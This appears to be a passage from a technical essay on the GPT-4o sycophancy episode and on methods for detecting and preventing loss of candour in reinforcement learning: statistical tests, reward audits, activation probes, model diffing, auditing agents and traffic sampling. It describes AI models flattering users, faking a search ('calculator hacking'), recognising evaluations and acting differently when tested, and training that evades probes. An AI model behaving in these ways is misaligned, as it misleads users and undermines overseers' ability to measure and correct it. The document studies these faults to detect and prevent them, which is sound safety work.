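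No launch test measured sycophancy. The omission is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, says that the assistant should help users, not "flatter them or agree with them all the time". The company was researching related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not added that work to its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the company "hadn't run the right tests". In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he also asks what those tests would have shown.

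The A/B tests couldn't fill the gap. They measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained on thumbs ratings or on users' choices between pairs of answers should do well on tests that measure the same things, whether or not its answers are good. The favourable results may therefore have reflected the same bias several times, rather than providing independent evidence of improvement.

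The tests could also have added to the bias. Engineers started with a handful of versions and released the one that users liked best. This is best-of-N again, applied to whole models instead of single answers, with users' reactions as the reward. If users liked flattery, this process would tend to pick one of the more flattering versions, even if the candidates differed in sycophancy only by chance and none of their rewards favoured it.

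Many users then objected to a model that the A/B testers had preferred. The most vocal users may have had different tastes from the rest. Another possible explanation is that users enjoy praise at first but tire of it after many answers. That would fit the first post's remark about short-term feedback, and a test that collects reactions to individual answers would not detect it.

OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

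Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning than OpenAI's account does. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if this discussion took place outside the formal testing, but they give different impressions of how much OpenAI knew. Neither is conclusive, because OpenAI was publicly explaining its own mistake and the newspaper relied partly on anonymous employees.

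### The decision to launch

The model had good test results, but some experts disliked it, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Some critics consider this decision a failure in its own right. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* goes further, arguing that expert testers should have a veto. It says that when experienced people sense something is wrong, the company should at least find out what is bothering them before deciding to go ahead. On this view, not having a sycophancy test is a lesser fault, because some failures will always lack a test, and hands-on testing exists to catch them.

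Lambert is more forgiving. He points out that new models often seem odd, that it's hard to identify what is wrong, and that researchers are used to trusting measurements over intuition. If expert testers had similar doubts about most new models, OpenAI could have learned little from hearing that this one felt "slightly off". Neither OpenAI nor its critics say how often testers had raised such concerns about models that later turned out to be fine.

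That objection is weaker if Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right. A team that sets up a channel to discuss excessive validation has more than a vague feeling, because it has identified a specific fault that the company's own rules prohibit. Someone could have tested for it quickly, for example by giving GG and HH a few hundred bad business plans and comparing how many each model praised.

The failure required both the training and the launch decision. Different rewards might have produced little sycophancy, and a decision not to launch would have kept it within the A/B tests. Correcting only the rewards would leave OpenAI exposed to the next unwanted behaviour that users happen to like, while training would keep producing models it can't release if it corrected only the launch process.

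Georgetown Law also points to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff and testing time in the year before the update. These cuts could have weakened the review, but the brief offers no evidence that the lost staff or longer testing would have caught this problem.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second post, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or expert judgement even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

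- add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its offline and A/B tests
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first post, OpenAI had promised changes to training as well. It would revise how it collected and used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, and would use both training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. It also planned more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities.

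*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* welcomes the commitment on blocking launches as a form of the veto it recommends. But it finds no promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, and it considers their use the underlying problem. It quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

According to Schechner and colleagues, OpenAI later said it had adjusted its training to prevent user feedback from becoming too powerful. This addresses the cause OpenAI had proposed, but outsiders can't tell how large the adjustment was without the old and new weights. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

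OpenAI still had commercial reasons to use such feedback. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and named the top of LM Arena as a target. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed by then that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on those signals. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

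GPT-4o itself stayed available to paying users until the following year. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

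## Detecting the loss

Outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning reduced GPT-4o's candour in April 2025, because OpenAI has published no tests comparing the SFT checkpoint with the finished model. Developers have both checkpoints of their own models, so they can make that comparison.

### What a finding of erosion needs

The developer gives the SFT checkpoint and the final model the same prompts, with the same system prompt, memories and sampling settings. A grader that was not used in the reward judges the answers. If the wanted behaviour is rarer in the final model by more than chance would explain, it has eroded. To attribute the loss to a particular reward signal, the developer also needs an ablation showing that the behaviour persists when that signal is removed from training.

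Simpler checks can give the wrong answer. Comparing a new release with the previous one shows what users will notice, but not whether either model is less candid than its SFT checkpoint. Comparing traffic from two different months mixes changes in the model with changes in what people ask. A reward model that scores flattery highly in training will still do so if the developer also uses it as the grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this by keeping their training rubrics out of the grader's prompt.

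### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a model agrees inappropriately in 2% of conversations before reinforcement learning and 3% afterwards. The developer wants a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power. Such a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the rates are equal, and detects a rise of this size 80% of the time. The number of conversations needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196+0.0291)}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}800.$$

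Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for the chosen significance level and power. With only 500 conversations per model, the test would detect the rise 17% of the time, so a result of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that the rate had not risen.

Detecting a large change in a common behaviour takes far fewer conversations than detecting a small change in a rare one. About 350 conversations per model are enough to detect a fall in the correction rate from 40% to 30%. It helps to test on prompts that call for the behaviour, because both the behaviour and its loss are rare in general traffic.

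The figure of 3,800 is based on a perfect grader and different prompts for each model. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions.

| Test for a rise from 2% to 3% | Conversations per model |
|---|---|
| Perfect grader, different prompts | 3,800 |
| Perfect grader, same prompts, and the new model repeats every failure of the old one | 780 |
| Grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers, different prompts | 12,000 |
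| Grader wrongly flags 14% of acceptable answers, different prompts | 29,000 |

Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number needed only if the models tend to fail on the same ones. If their failures are unrelated, the developer still needs about 3,800 prompts.

The 14% comes from the check on Meta's grader, which flagged 24 of the roughly 167 answers that most human labellers had accepted. If only 2% of a model's answers deserved a flag, a grader with that error rate would flag about 16%, and about seven in eight of those flags would be wrong. The grader's error rate may be lower on ordinary traffic, where many answers are easy to judge.

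A grader's bias does more harm when it differs between the models before and after training. A grader that mistakes warmth for agreement will report more sycophancy after training that made the model friendlier, even if the model corrects users as often as before. A grader that shares the reward model's bias towards flattery may report no change even when the model corrects users half as often. Developers can check whether the grader's error rate has changed by having people label a sample of answers from each model separately. They can also use graders from different companies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their audit of preference data with two more graders and found results in the same direction.

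Testing many behaviours also raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer who tests 20 unchanged behaviours at the 5% level should expect one on average. A second test on fresh prompts will usually expose it.

### Auditing the reward before training

Developers can find out before training which behaviours the reward will disfavour. They first list the behaviours they want to keep, including small habits such as admitting ignorance, asking clarifying questions and answering in one language. For each behaviour, they need prompts that call for it and similar prompts that don't. If the behaviour is pointing out a user's mistake, for example, half the prompts could come from founders whose forecasts assume that no customers will cancel, and half from founders whose forecasts are sensible.

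Developers then need answers with and without the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues produced theirs by instructing a model to support the user or to be accurate, which may also have changed the style. A developer can avoid most of that difference by taking an answer that corrects the user well and deleting only the sentences that make the correction. The two versions then differ in little except the correction and the length. Some answers should still come from the SFT model without special instructions, because training will start from those answers.

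The developer scores every answer with each reward signal and subtracts that signal's average for the prompt, since only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Multiplying the results by the signal's weight gives its contribution to the reward gap between answers with the behaviour and answers without it. The developer should report the share of prompts on which the gap goes against the behaviour, because an average can hide these prompts. The report should also include the top scores among answers with and without the behaviour, because the top-scoring answers dominate under strong optimisation pressure.

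The same scores give a forecast. If $g_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, and $r_i$ is its combined reward, the ideal solution implies a rate after training of about

$$\hat{p}_\beta = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta r_i}}.$$

The forecast becomes less reliable as $\beta$ grows, because a few answers carry most of the weight. In the earlier example, 6% of all answers were rewrites charming enough to score 2, and at $\beta = 5$ they reduced corrections from 40% to 4%. With the same $\beta$, 100 sampled answers are about as informative as seven equally weighted ones. A sample of 20 has a 29% chance of containing no charming rewrites, in which case the forecast would show corrections rising to about 90%.

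Best-of-N selection with the combined reward provides a cheap rehearsal. The developer applies it to the SFT model's answers and checks whether the behaviour becomes rarer as the number of samples, $N$, grows. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in its rate is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Their result for reinforcement learning describes only the ideal solution, but this one describes the selection procedure exactly.

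An audit of this kind describes the model at the start of training. During training, the model may start writing high-scoring answers it never wrote before, or carry over a habit from prompts the developer didn't audit. Developers can repeat the audit on answers saved from the training run, as OpenAI did when it compared the rewards of answers that mentioned goblins with those that didn't.

### Checkpoints and ablations during training

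During training, developers run each checkpoint on a fixed set of held-out prompts and plot the rate of each behaviour against the average reward. *What Broke & Why* also recommends measuring the KL divergence from the base model on neutral prompts every 25 to 50 steps, to catch general drift that doesn't appear in the loss or the reward. A rare behaviour can disappear with very little divergence, so developers still have to count the behaviours they care about.

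An immediate decline in the curve suggests that the cause is a negative reward gap, while a later decline suggests overoptimisation. A decline on subjects that training never covered suggests that the model has generalised the change from other prompts.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with 20 values, the effect had a consistent direction well before it was large. After 10 steps, 14 of the 20 models trained to emphasise a value scored higher on the seven-point agreeability scale than their counterparts trained on its opposite. Chance alone would produce at least 14 about 6% of the time. By step 250, all 20 scored higher and all 20 agreed inappropriately more often. The average difference in inappropriate agreement was then 1.07 percentage points, about a third of its final size.

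A developer training only one of those pairs could easily have missed the change. The researchers tested each model on 3,328 prompts. If the two models in a pair were given unrelated prompts, that would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 3.3 points at these rates, but the average difference at the end of training was only 2.95 points. Using the same prompts for both models makes smaller differences easier to detect, but the stronger evidence is that the difference was in the same direction in all 20 pairs.

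A falling curve still doesn't show which signal caused the fall. The obvious ablation is to remove one signal and train again, but this can change two things at once. The model is no longer rewarded for whatever that signal favoured, and the remaining signals gain influence if the weights must add up to one or if the algorithm rescales the total. The replacement-signal experiment suggested for the April update separates these two effects. An easy way to make the replacement is to shuffle the signal's scores among the answers to each prompt. If corrections recover even with the shuffled scores, the signal was rewarding agreement, not just diluting the other signals.

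Ablations can also be hard to interpret when several signals add together. In the earlier example, each of the three additions looked harmless when tested alone, but removing any one from the full set lowers agreement from 53% to 8.4%, which makes each seem responsible for nearly the whole problem. In log-odds, each addition contributes 2.5 in both tests. Developers should therefore report ablations in log-odds as well as percentage points, and always test the full combination they intend to release.

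Testing every combination of three additions takes eight training runs, and ten additions would take 1,024. A more practical plan is to train with the full set, with the main signal alone, and with each addition left out in turn. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds can end with different rates, and the sample-size formula doesn't cover this variation. If two runs that differ only in their seed end three points apart, a three-point difference after leaving out an addition doesn't show that the addition had an effect, however many conversations the developer tested.

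### Tracking sycophancy inside the model

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in them that corresponds to a concept. To find one for sycophancy, they collect activations from sycophantic and candid answers at one layer of the network and subtract the average of one group from the average of the other. If $v$ is the resulting direction and $z$ is the activation for a new answer, a simple detector called a linear probe gives it the score

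$$q(z) = \langle z, v\rangle + b,$$

where the inner product measures how far $z$ points along $v$, and $b$ is a constant. A developer can plot this score at every checkpoint, which costs less than having another model grade thousands of answers.

Training can make a probe unreliable because it changes the activations the probe reads. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers use a probe in the training objective to discourage a behaviour. They found that the probe can stop working in three ways: the concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a nonlinear pattern that no linear probe can detect. The risk was greatest when training could adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score. The probe stayed largely reliable when it only scored finished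 answers.

In most of the settings tested, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model could detect the concept again, and this also held when sycophancy was reduced during DPO in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. If a developer monitors the probe's score but never trains on it, training does not directly reward evading the probe, but the direction that represents the behaviour can still drift. Refitting the probe on labelled answers from later checkpoints shows whether the behaviour has changed or only its direction.

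Even an accurate probe may measure the wrong thing. Fel and colleagues distinguish concepts that a model represents from concepts that affect its output, and note that a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. Similarly, a model may have to recognise that a founder wants agreement before it can resist giving it. A higher probe score could therefore mean that the model flatters more or that it is better at recognising pressure to flatter.

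Monitoring one direction may also miss some of the behaviour. Earlier work controlled sycophancy by adjusting activations along a direction extracted for that trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) instead used directions extracted from general roles such as sceptic and judge. Selected critical roles reduced the paper's measure of sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built direction in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although the directions were quite different. If changes along several directions affect sycophancy, a monitor that tracks only one can show no change while the model becomes more agreeable. A change in the score is a reason to read the answers, but monitoring the score can't replace comparing them.

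### Comparing finished models automatically

All these methods require developers to decide in advance what to look for, but model diffing searches for differences between two models without a predefined list. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which both models answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a claim, such as "this model uses more tables". A judge then tests the claims on 500 new prompts, recording how often the described behaviour appears and how often the claim names the right model.

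The method found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers confirmed by direct count that the newer version put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. But the method missed the main change in a model that other researchers had trained to assume its users were women. Few WildChat prompts gave the model a chance to reveal that assumption, and it did so rarely and inconsistently even on those.

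Lost corrections could go unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 prompts contain a mistaken belief, and that training cuts the share the model corrects from 40% to 20%. The old model would correct eight and the new model four, a difference that could be easy to miss among thousands of remarks about length and formatting. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts suited to the behaviours of interest, which here means prompts from users who are wrong about something. They don't consider the method sufficient on its own for a safety audit.

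Developers with access to a model's internals can also compare the scores that two models give to possible next tokens on the same texts. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this and lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more. This should work well for a habit like mentioning goblins, but it is less suited to corrections, which have no characteristic vocabulary.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal representations of two models to isolate features that only one of them has. It suggests that such a comparison could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. Its examples come from open models and include features linked to political loyalties and copyright refusals, so the suggestion about GPT-4o remains untested.

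### Auditing agents and models that recognise tests

Some faults appear only over several turns, such as when a founder objects twice to a correction and the model withdraws it. Auditing agents can search for these faults. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, the person running the audit supplies only a short description of each scenario. One language model then plays the user and any tools, adapting its messages to what the tested model does, and a judge model scores the transcript. According to Anthropic, Petri tests for sycophancy among other faults, and the company has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has integrated Petri with Bloom, a tool that tests one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs.

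Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 scenarios, two auditors and three judges, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each model. Each transcript has three scores and each scenario has six, so the scores aren't independent. Anthropic warns that the scores' absolute values depend on which scenarios the developers chose. Petri is therefore better for finding a fault than for estimating how often users will encounter it.

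An adaptive auditor also has a different conversation with each model, so its results don't meet the requirement for identical prompts. If it finds a conversation in which the final model gives way, the developer can cut the transcript just before that answer and have the SFT checkpoint and the final model each continue it many times. This shows whether the later training changed how often the model gives way at that point.

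Models can also recognise artificial conversations as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. When not asked, the model raised the possibility of a test much less often, in 27% of its reasoning on tests for scheming and 1.2% on tests for reward hacking.

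Reinforcement learning could hide the loss of a behaviour if it also makes the model better at detecting tests. The SFT checkpoint might correct users equally often in tests and in real use, while the final model does so mainly when it detects a test. Comparing the two on artificial prompts would then show no loss.

Anthropic tried to make Petri's conversations more realistic by rewriting scenarios and by having a classifier send implausible messages back for revision. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Some models also took less unprompted initiative, apparently because they missed the bait once it was less conspicuous. A change in behaviour after such edits may therefore come from the altered test rather than from the model no longer suspecting that it is being tested. Sycophancy tests are easier to disguise, because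 it is ordinary for a user to have a flawed business plan.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid most artificial cues by reusing real conversations. In the OpenAI study, researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. They searched these answers for new faults and used graders to estimate how often known faults would occur after release. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to check their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments in the GPT-5 series.

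GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. The forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of the 13 for OpenAI's usual sets of challenging prompts.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were much rougher, usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, the simulation also did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers attribute many of the largest errors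 to differences between the simulated setting and the real product.

A rise in sycophancy from 2% to 3% is smaller than those errors. But a developer looking for erosion only needs to measure the difference between two checkpoints, not predict the real rate. The SFT checkpoint and the final model could both continue the same real conversations in the same simulated setting, which would combine realistic prompts with a before-and-after comparison. Many of the setting's faults should then affect both models equally.

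The replay covers one answer at a time, so it can miss flattery that develops as the user and the new model respond to each other. It also misses very rare failures, because a sample of a million conversations will usually contain no example of one that happens once in ten million.

Researchers outside OpenAI can use WildChat instead, but the forecasts are less accurate. They differed from real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent traffic.

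### Why approval cannot reveal a fault that users like

An A/B test that compares users' ratings can't expose a fault that users like, because more of the fault raises the score.

Suppose the old model agrees with 20% of flawed business plans and the new one agrees with 35%. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the answers that agree and 45% of the answers that correct them. Approval therefore rises from 48% to just over 50%. In general, the change in approval equals the change in the rate of the fault multiplied by the difference in approval between answers with and without it. If users like the fault, a model that shows it more often appears to have improved. Testing more users won't help, because they do prefer the new model, and a larger sample only makes the company more certain of that.

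The company can still use the random assignment by having an independent grader check both groups' conversations for inappropriate agreement, instead of counting user ratings. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should ask similar questions, at least at first. Later conversations are less comparable, since people who get used to praise may start asking for it. The company could also ask users about an answer weeks later, when the founder knows how many subscribers cancelled.

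### Sampling traffic after release

After release, developers can measure sycophancy in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from unique users, about 639,000. One classifier identified roughly 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives, and another checked these for sycophancy by Claude.

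It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but the rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. A single average would therefore hide a large change in relationship advice. Only about 6% of all conversations asked for personal guidance, so collecting 3,800 such conversations would take a random sample of about 63,000.

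The grader assessed willingness to push back, firmness when challenged, proportionate praise and frankness. Under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition, a model should respect claims based on faith without challenging them, so some of the 38% may be acceptable answers. Anthropic checked only a small subset of the grader's decisions by hand and acknowledges that the grader may have misclassified conversations.

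Anthropic compared new Claude models with old ones by having the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with previous replies that appear to be its own. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. But choosing conversations in which older models failed can favour a newer model, which may fail in different ones. Adding randomly selected conversations would correct for that.

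Traffic sampling can show that sycophancy is common or rising, but not that reinforcement learning caused it. In the OpenAI study, the rate of a typical fault varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. OpenAI changed system prompts during deployments, which may explain part of that variation. A developer who sees sycophancy rise in traffic therefore has to go back to the saved checkpoints and the comparison with and without user context before attributing the rise to the reward.

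### Behaviours nobody thought to list

Any list of wanted behaviours will be incomplete, and complaints are one way to discover what is missing. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this systematically. Language models searched for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, then checked whether something ChatGPT did could have caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's published rules. The method found that ChatGPT had, for example, promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and ended eight answers in a row with the same unnecessary question.

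Like approval ratings, it can miss flattery, which often improves the user's mood. A founder who is told that her forecast is excellent has no reason to become upset until the results come in. Developers could add a random sample of conversations in which users became happier, and ask the same models whether ChatGPT had earned that reaction honestly.

Automatic audits of replayed conversations can also find unlisted faults. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that theirs would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is a retrospective finding about one fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence of how often such audits miss faults.

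Searching a model's answers won't find a correction it left out, but comparing them with the SFT checkpoint's answers to the same messages can reveal the omission if the checkpoint included the correction. A developer can keep the SFT checkpoint after training and have it answer a random sample of current conversations alongside the released model. Reviewers can then look for anything useful that appears only in the checkpoint's answers, without deciding beforehand what to look for. This can't detect the loss of a behaviour that had already dropped out of the SFT examples, so the comparison should also include SFT checkpoints from earlier model generations.

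## Ways to keep the behaviour, and what they cost

A developer who finds that a model has become less candid can test whether underweighting is the cause by retraining with a heavier weight on the main signal. In the earlier example with three added signals, the main signal scored candour 0.6 higher than agreement, but the additions together scored agreement 0.75 higher, so the model ended up agreeing 53% of the time. Multiplying the main signal's weight by 1.25 makes these differences equal and returns agreement to 20%, its rate after SFT. Doubling the weight cuts agreement to 0.3%. If retraining restores the corrections, underweighting was at least part of the cause. If even doubling the weight changes little, the main signal probably doesn't separate candid answers from agreeing ones on those prompts.

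Penalising sycophancy directly should reduce it whether it came from the example answers, the raters' preferences or a diluted reward signal, so a successful penalty doesn't identify the cause. Restoring the main signal's weight is a better test of whether dilution was the cause, but it changes more than a penalty on agreement does, because it also strengthens everything else that signal rewards, including mistakes.

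### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues work out how small such a penalty can be. The penalty applies only to prompts in which the user reveals a false belief. On those prompts, the corrected reward is $r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty and $A(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't.

Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting policy's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the average among its other answers. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $m_1/m_0$, and the penalty multiplies them by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. The two effects cancel when

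$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}.$$

In the example, agreeing answers score 0.15 higher after all three additions, so the penalty must be at least 0.15 to cancel the advantage. A penalty of 0.15 brings agreement back down from 53% to 20%. A developer who considers 20% too high needs a larger penalty, and 0.30 would lower the rate to about 5%.

The formula treats the SFT model's behaviour as the standard. In one of the invented accounts of the GPT-4o update, reinforcement learning cut flattery from 30% to 13%, so the smallest penalty would be zero. But the previous release's rate was 5%, so users would have seen flattery more than double.

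This penalty scales down the probability of every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same factor, so it preserves the proportions among the agreeing answers and among the corrections. If training has taught the model to write clearer corrections, the model keeps that improvement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting one, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that training would otherwise have produced.

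The penalty has to match the optimisation pressure. In the case of the charming rewrites, a few agreeing answers had very high scores. The formula gives a penalty of zero at $\beta = 1$, where training made corrections more common, and 0.54 at $\beta = 5$. A developer who chose the penalty after a short run would set it too low for a longer one.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation at scale, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement at its starting level. The rate can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Suppose half the prompts have a reward gap of 0.30 in favour of agreement and the other half have no gap, with a starting rate of 20% and $\beta = 10$. A penalty of about 0.21 keeps the average at 20%, but the model agrees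 37% of the time on the first half and 3% on the second.

Shapira and colleagues support the proposal with a proof but have not tested it in a full training run. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It is still unknown whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the other benefits of training than a cruder one does.

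### Recognising agreement and false beliefs

The developer needs a detector for agreement, such as a language model acting as judge or a probe on the model's activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is often implicit, or conveyed by what an answer leaves out, so a detector will confuse neutrality with soft endorsement. Training then favours agreement that the detector misses, such as an answer that accepts the founder's forecast with a token caveat, and measured agreement would fall almost to zero even though the model still agreed with users.

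The developer also has to know which users are wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 messages contain a false belief, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 90 of the other 900. Half of the flagged users are right. If the model would otherwise agree with these correct users 90% of the time, a penalty of 0.15 with $\beta = 10$ cuts that to 67%. The model would more often dispute sensible forecasts, such as one from a founder who had allowed for cancellations.

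A test in which users never make valid claims, such as SycoDrift, cannot detect needless disagreement, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure does not count inappropriate pushback. Anyone who trains a model to lower its sycophancy score needs a second score for needless disagreement, measured on users who are right.

### Constraints instead of weights

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one signal can offset a loss on any other. A constraint prevents this by requiring an answer to meet a condition before another signal counts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests using one to stop the chatbot from repeatedly saying goodbye. The heart reward would count only for answers that score high on helpfulness. The helpfulness model should give a farewell a high score where the user expects one and a low score elsewhere. Meta left the idea for future work.

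The table applies it to the coffee pitch with invented scores and a weight of 1 for each signal.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Approval | Weighted sum | Approval counted only if helpfulness is at least 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Smooth rewrite | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The rewrite scores 0.3 higher under the weighted sum, while the correction scores 0.6 higher under the constraint. But if the threshold is 1.0, both answers meet it and the rewrite scores higher again. A constraint protects candour only if the helpfulness model scores candid answers higher than the others and the threshold falls between the two.

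Choosing the threshold is awkward because a helpfulness score fitted to comparisons has no natural zero. A score of 1.3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Comparing each answer's score with the SFT model's typical score on the same prompt would be safer. Meta would also have to score answers to real users' prompts for helpfulness, whereas in its experiment each reward model had its own set of prompts.

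The best evidence for this kind of rule comes from outside conversation. When Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, changing the weight on brevity finally had the expected effects. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a method for chat called "safe-completions", which trains models to give the most helpful answer the safety policy allows. OpenAI reports that this method improved both safety and helpfulness compared with models trained to refuse. That comparison doesn't show whether a constraint works better than a weighted sum, because the older models learned a different rule about what to refuse.

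A developer can also constrain the average rate of a behaviour and let training adjust the penalty until the model meets the limit. This helps when the training recipe keeps changing. Suppose the developer in the example adds a fourth signal that scores agreement another 0.25 higher. With the fixed penalty of 0.15, agreement rises from 20% to 75%. A constraint at 20% would raise the penalty to 0.40 and keep agreement there. But unless the developer also tracked the penalty, they might not notice how strongly the new signal favoured agreement.

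### Staying close to earlier behaviour

A stronger KL penalty reduces all the effects of training. Halving $\beta$ from 10 to 5 in the example lowers agreement from 53% to 35%. If some useful quality also starts at 20% and the reward scores it 0.5 higher, its final rate falls from 97% to 75%. No setting of $\beta$ brings agreement below 20%, because agreement still earns a higher reward. Meta used a KL penalty throughout its heart experiment, and the model trained with the largest heart weight still said "bye" about four times as often as the baseline.

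Mixing earlier training data into reinforcement learning is more selective. InstructGPT did this in 2022 with pretraining text, to limit losses on public language benchmarks. The method adds a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

$D$ is the retained data and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The term rewards the model for continuing to give the retained answers a high probability, however the reward model scores them. Pretraining text would mainly help preserve knowledge and fluency. To preserve corrections, $D$ should contain example answers that correct users.

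Suppose that $D$ consists of answers to the example's prompt, 20% of which agree with the user. Agreement at the optimum then falls from 53% to 36% with $\gamma = 0.1$, and to 22% with $\gamma = 1$. The added term covers only the prompts in $D$, so it doesn't weaken training on other prompts, except through shared parameters.

The added term also protects rare behaviours better than the KL penalty, which increases only slightly when the model drops them. The added term grows without limit as the probability of the retained answers approaches zero. But imitation preserves whatever the examples contain, including any tendency to let users' mistakes pass.

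### Training on situations that call for the behaviour

If the reward scores a behaviour correctly but training never includes a prompt where it matters, changing the reward's weights won't help. Shi and colleagues restored most of their models' willingness to say "I don't know" by making a tenth of the training problems unsolvable. OpenAI similarly gave gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks depended on network access the model didn't have, some tools returned errors, and some questions referred to missing images.

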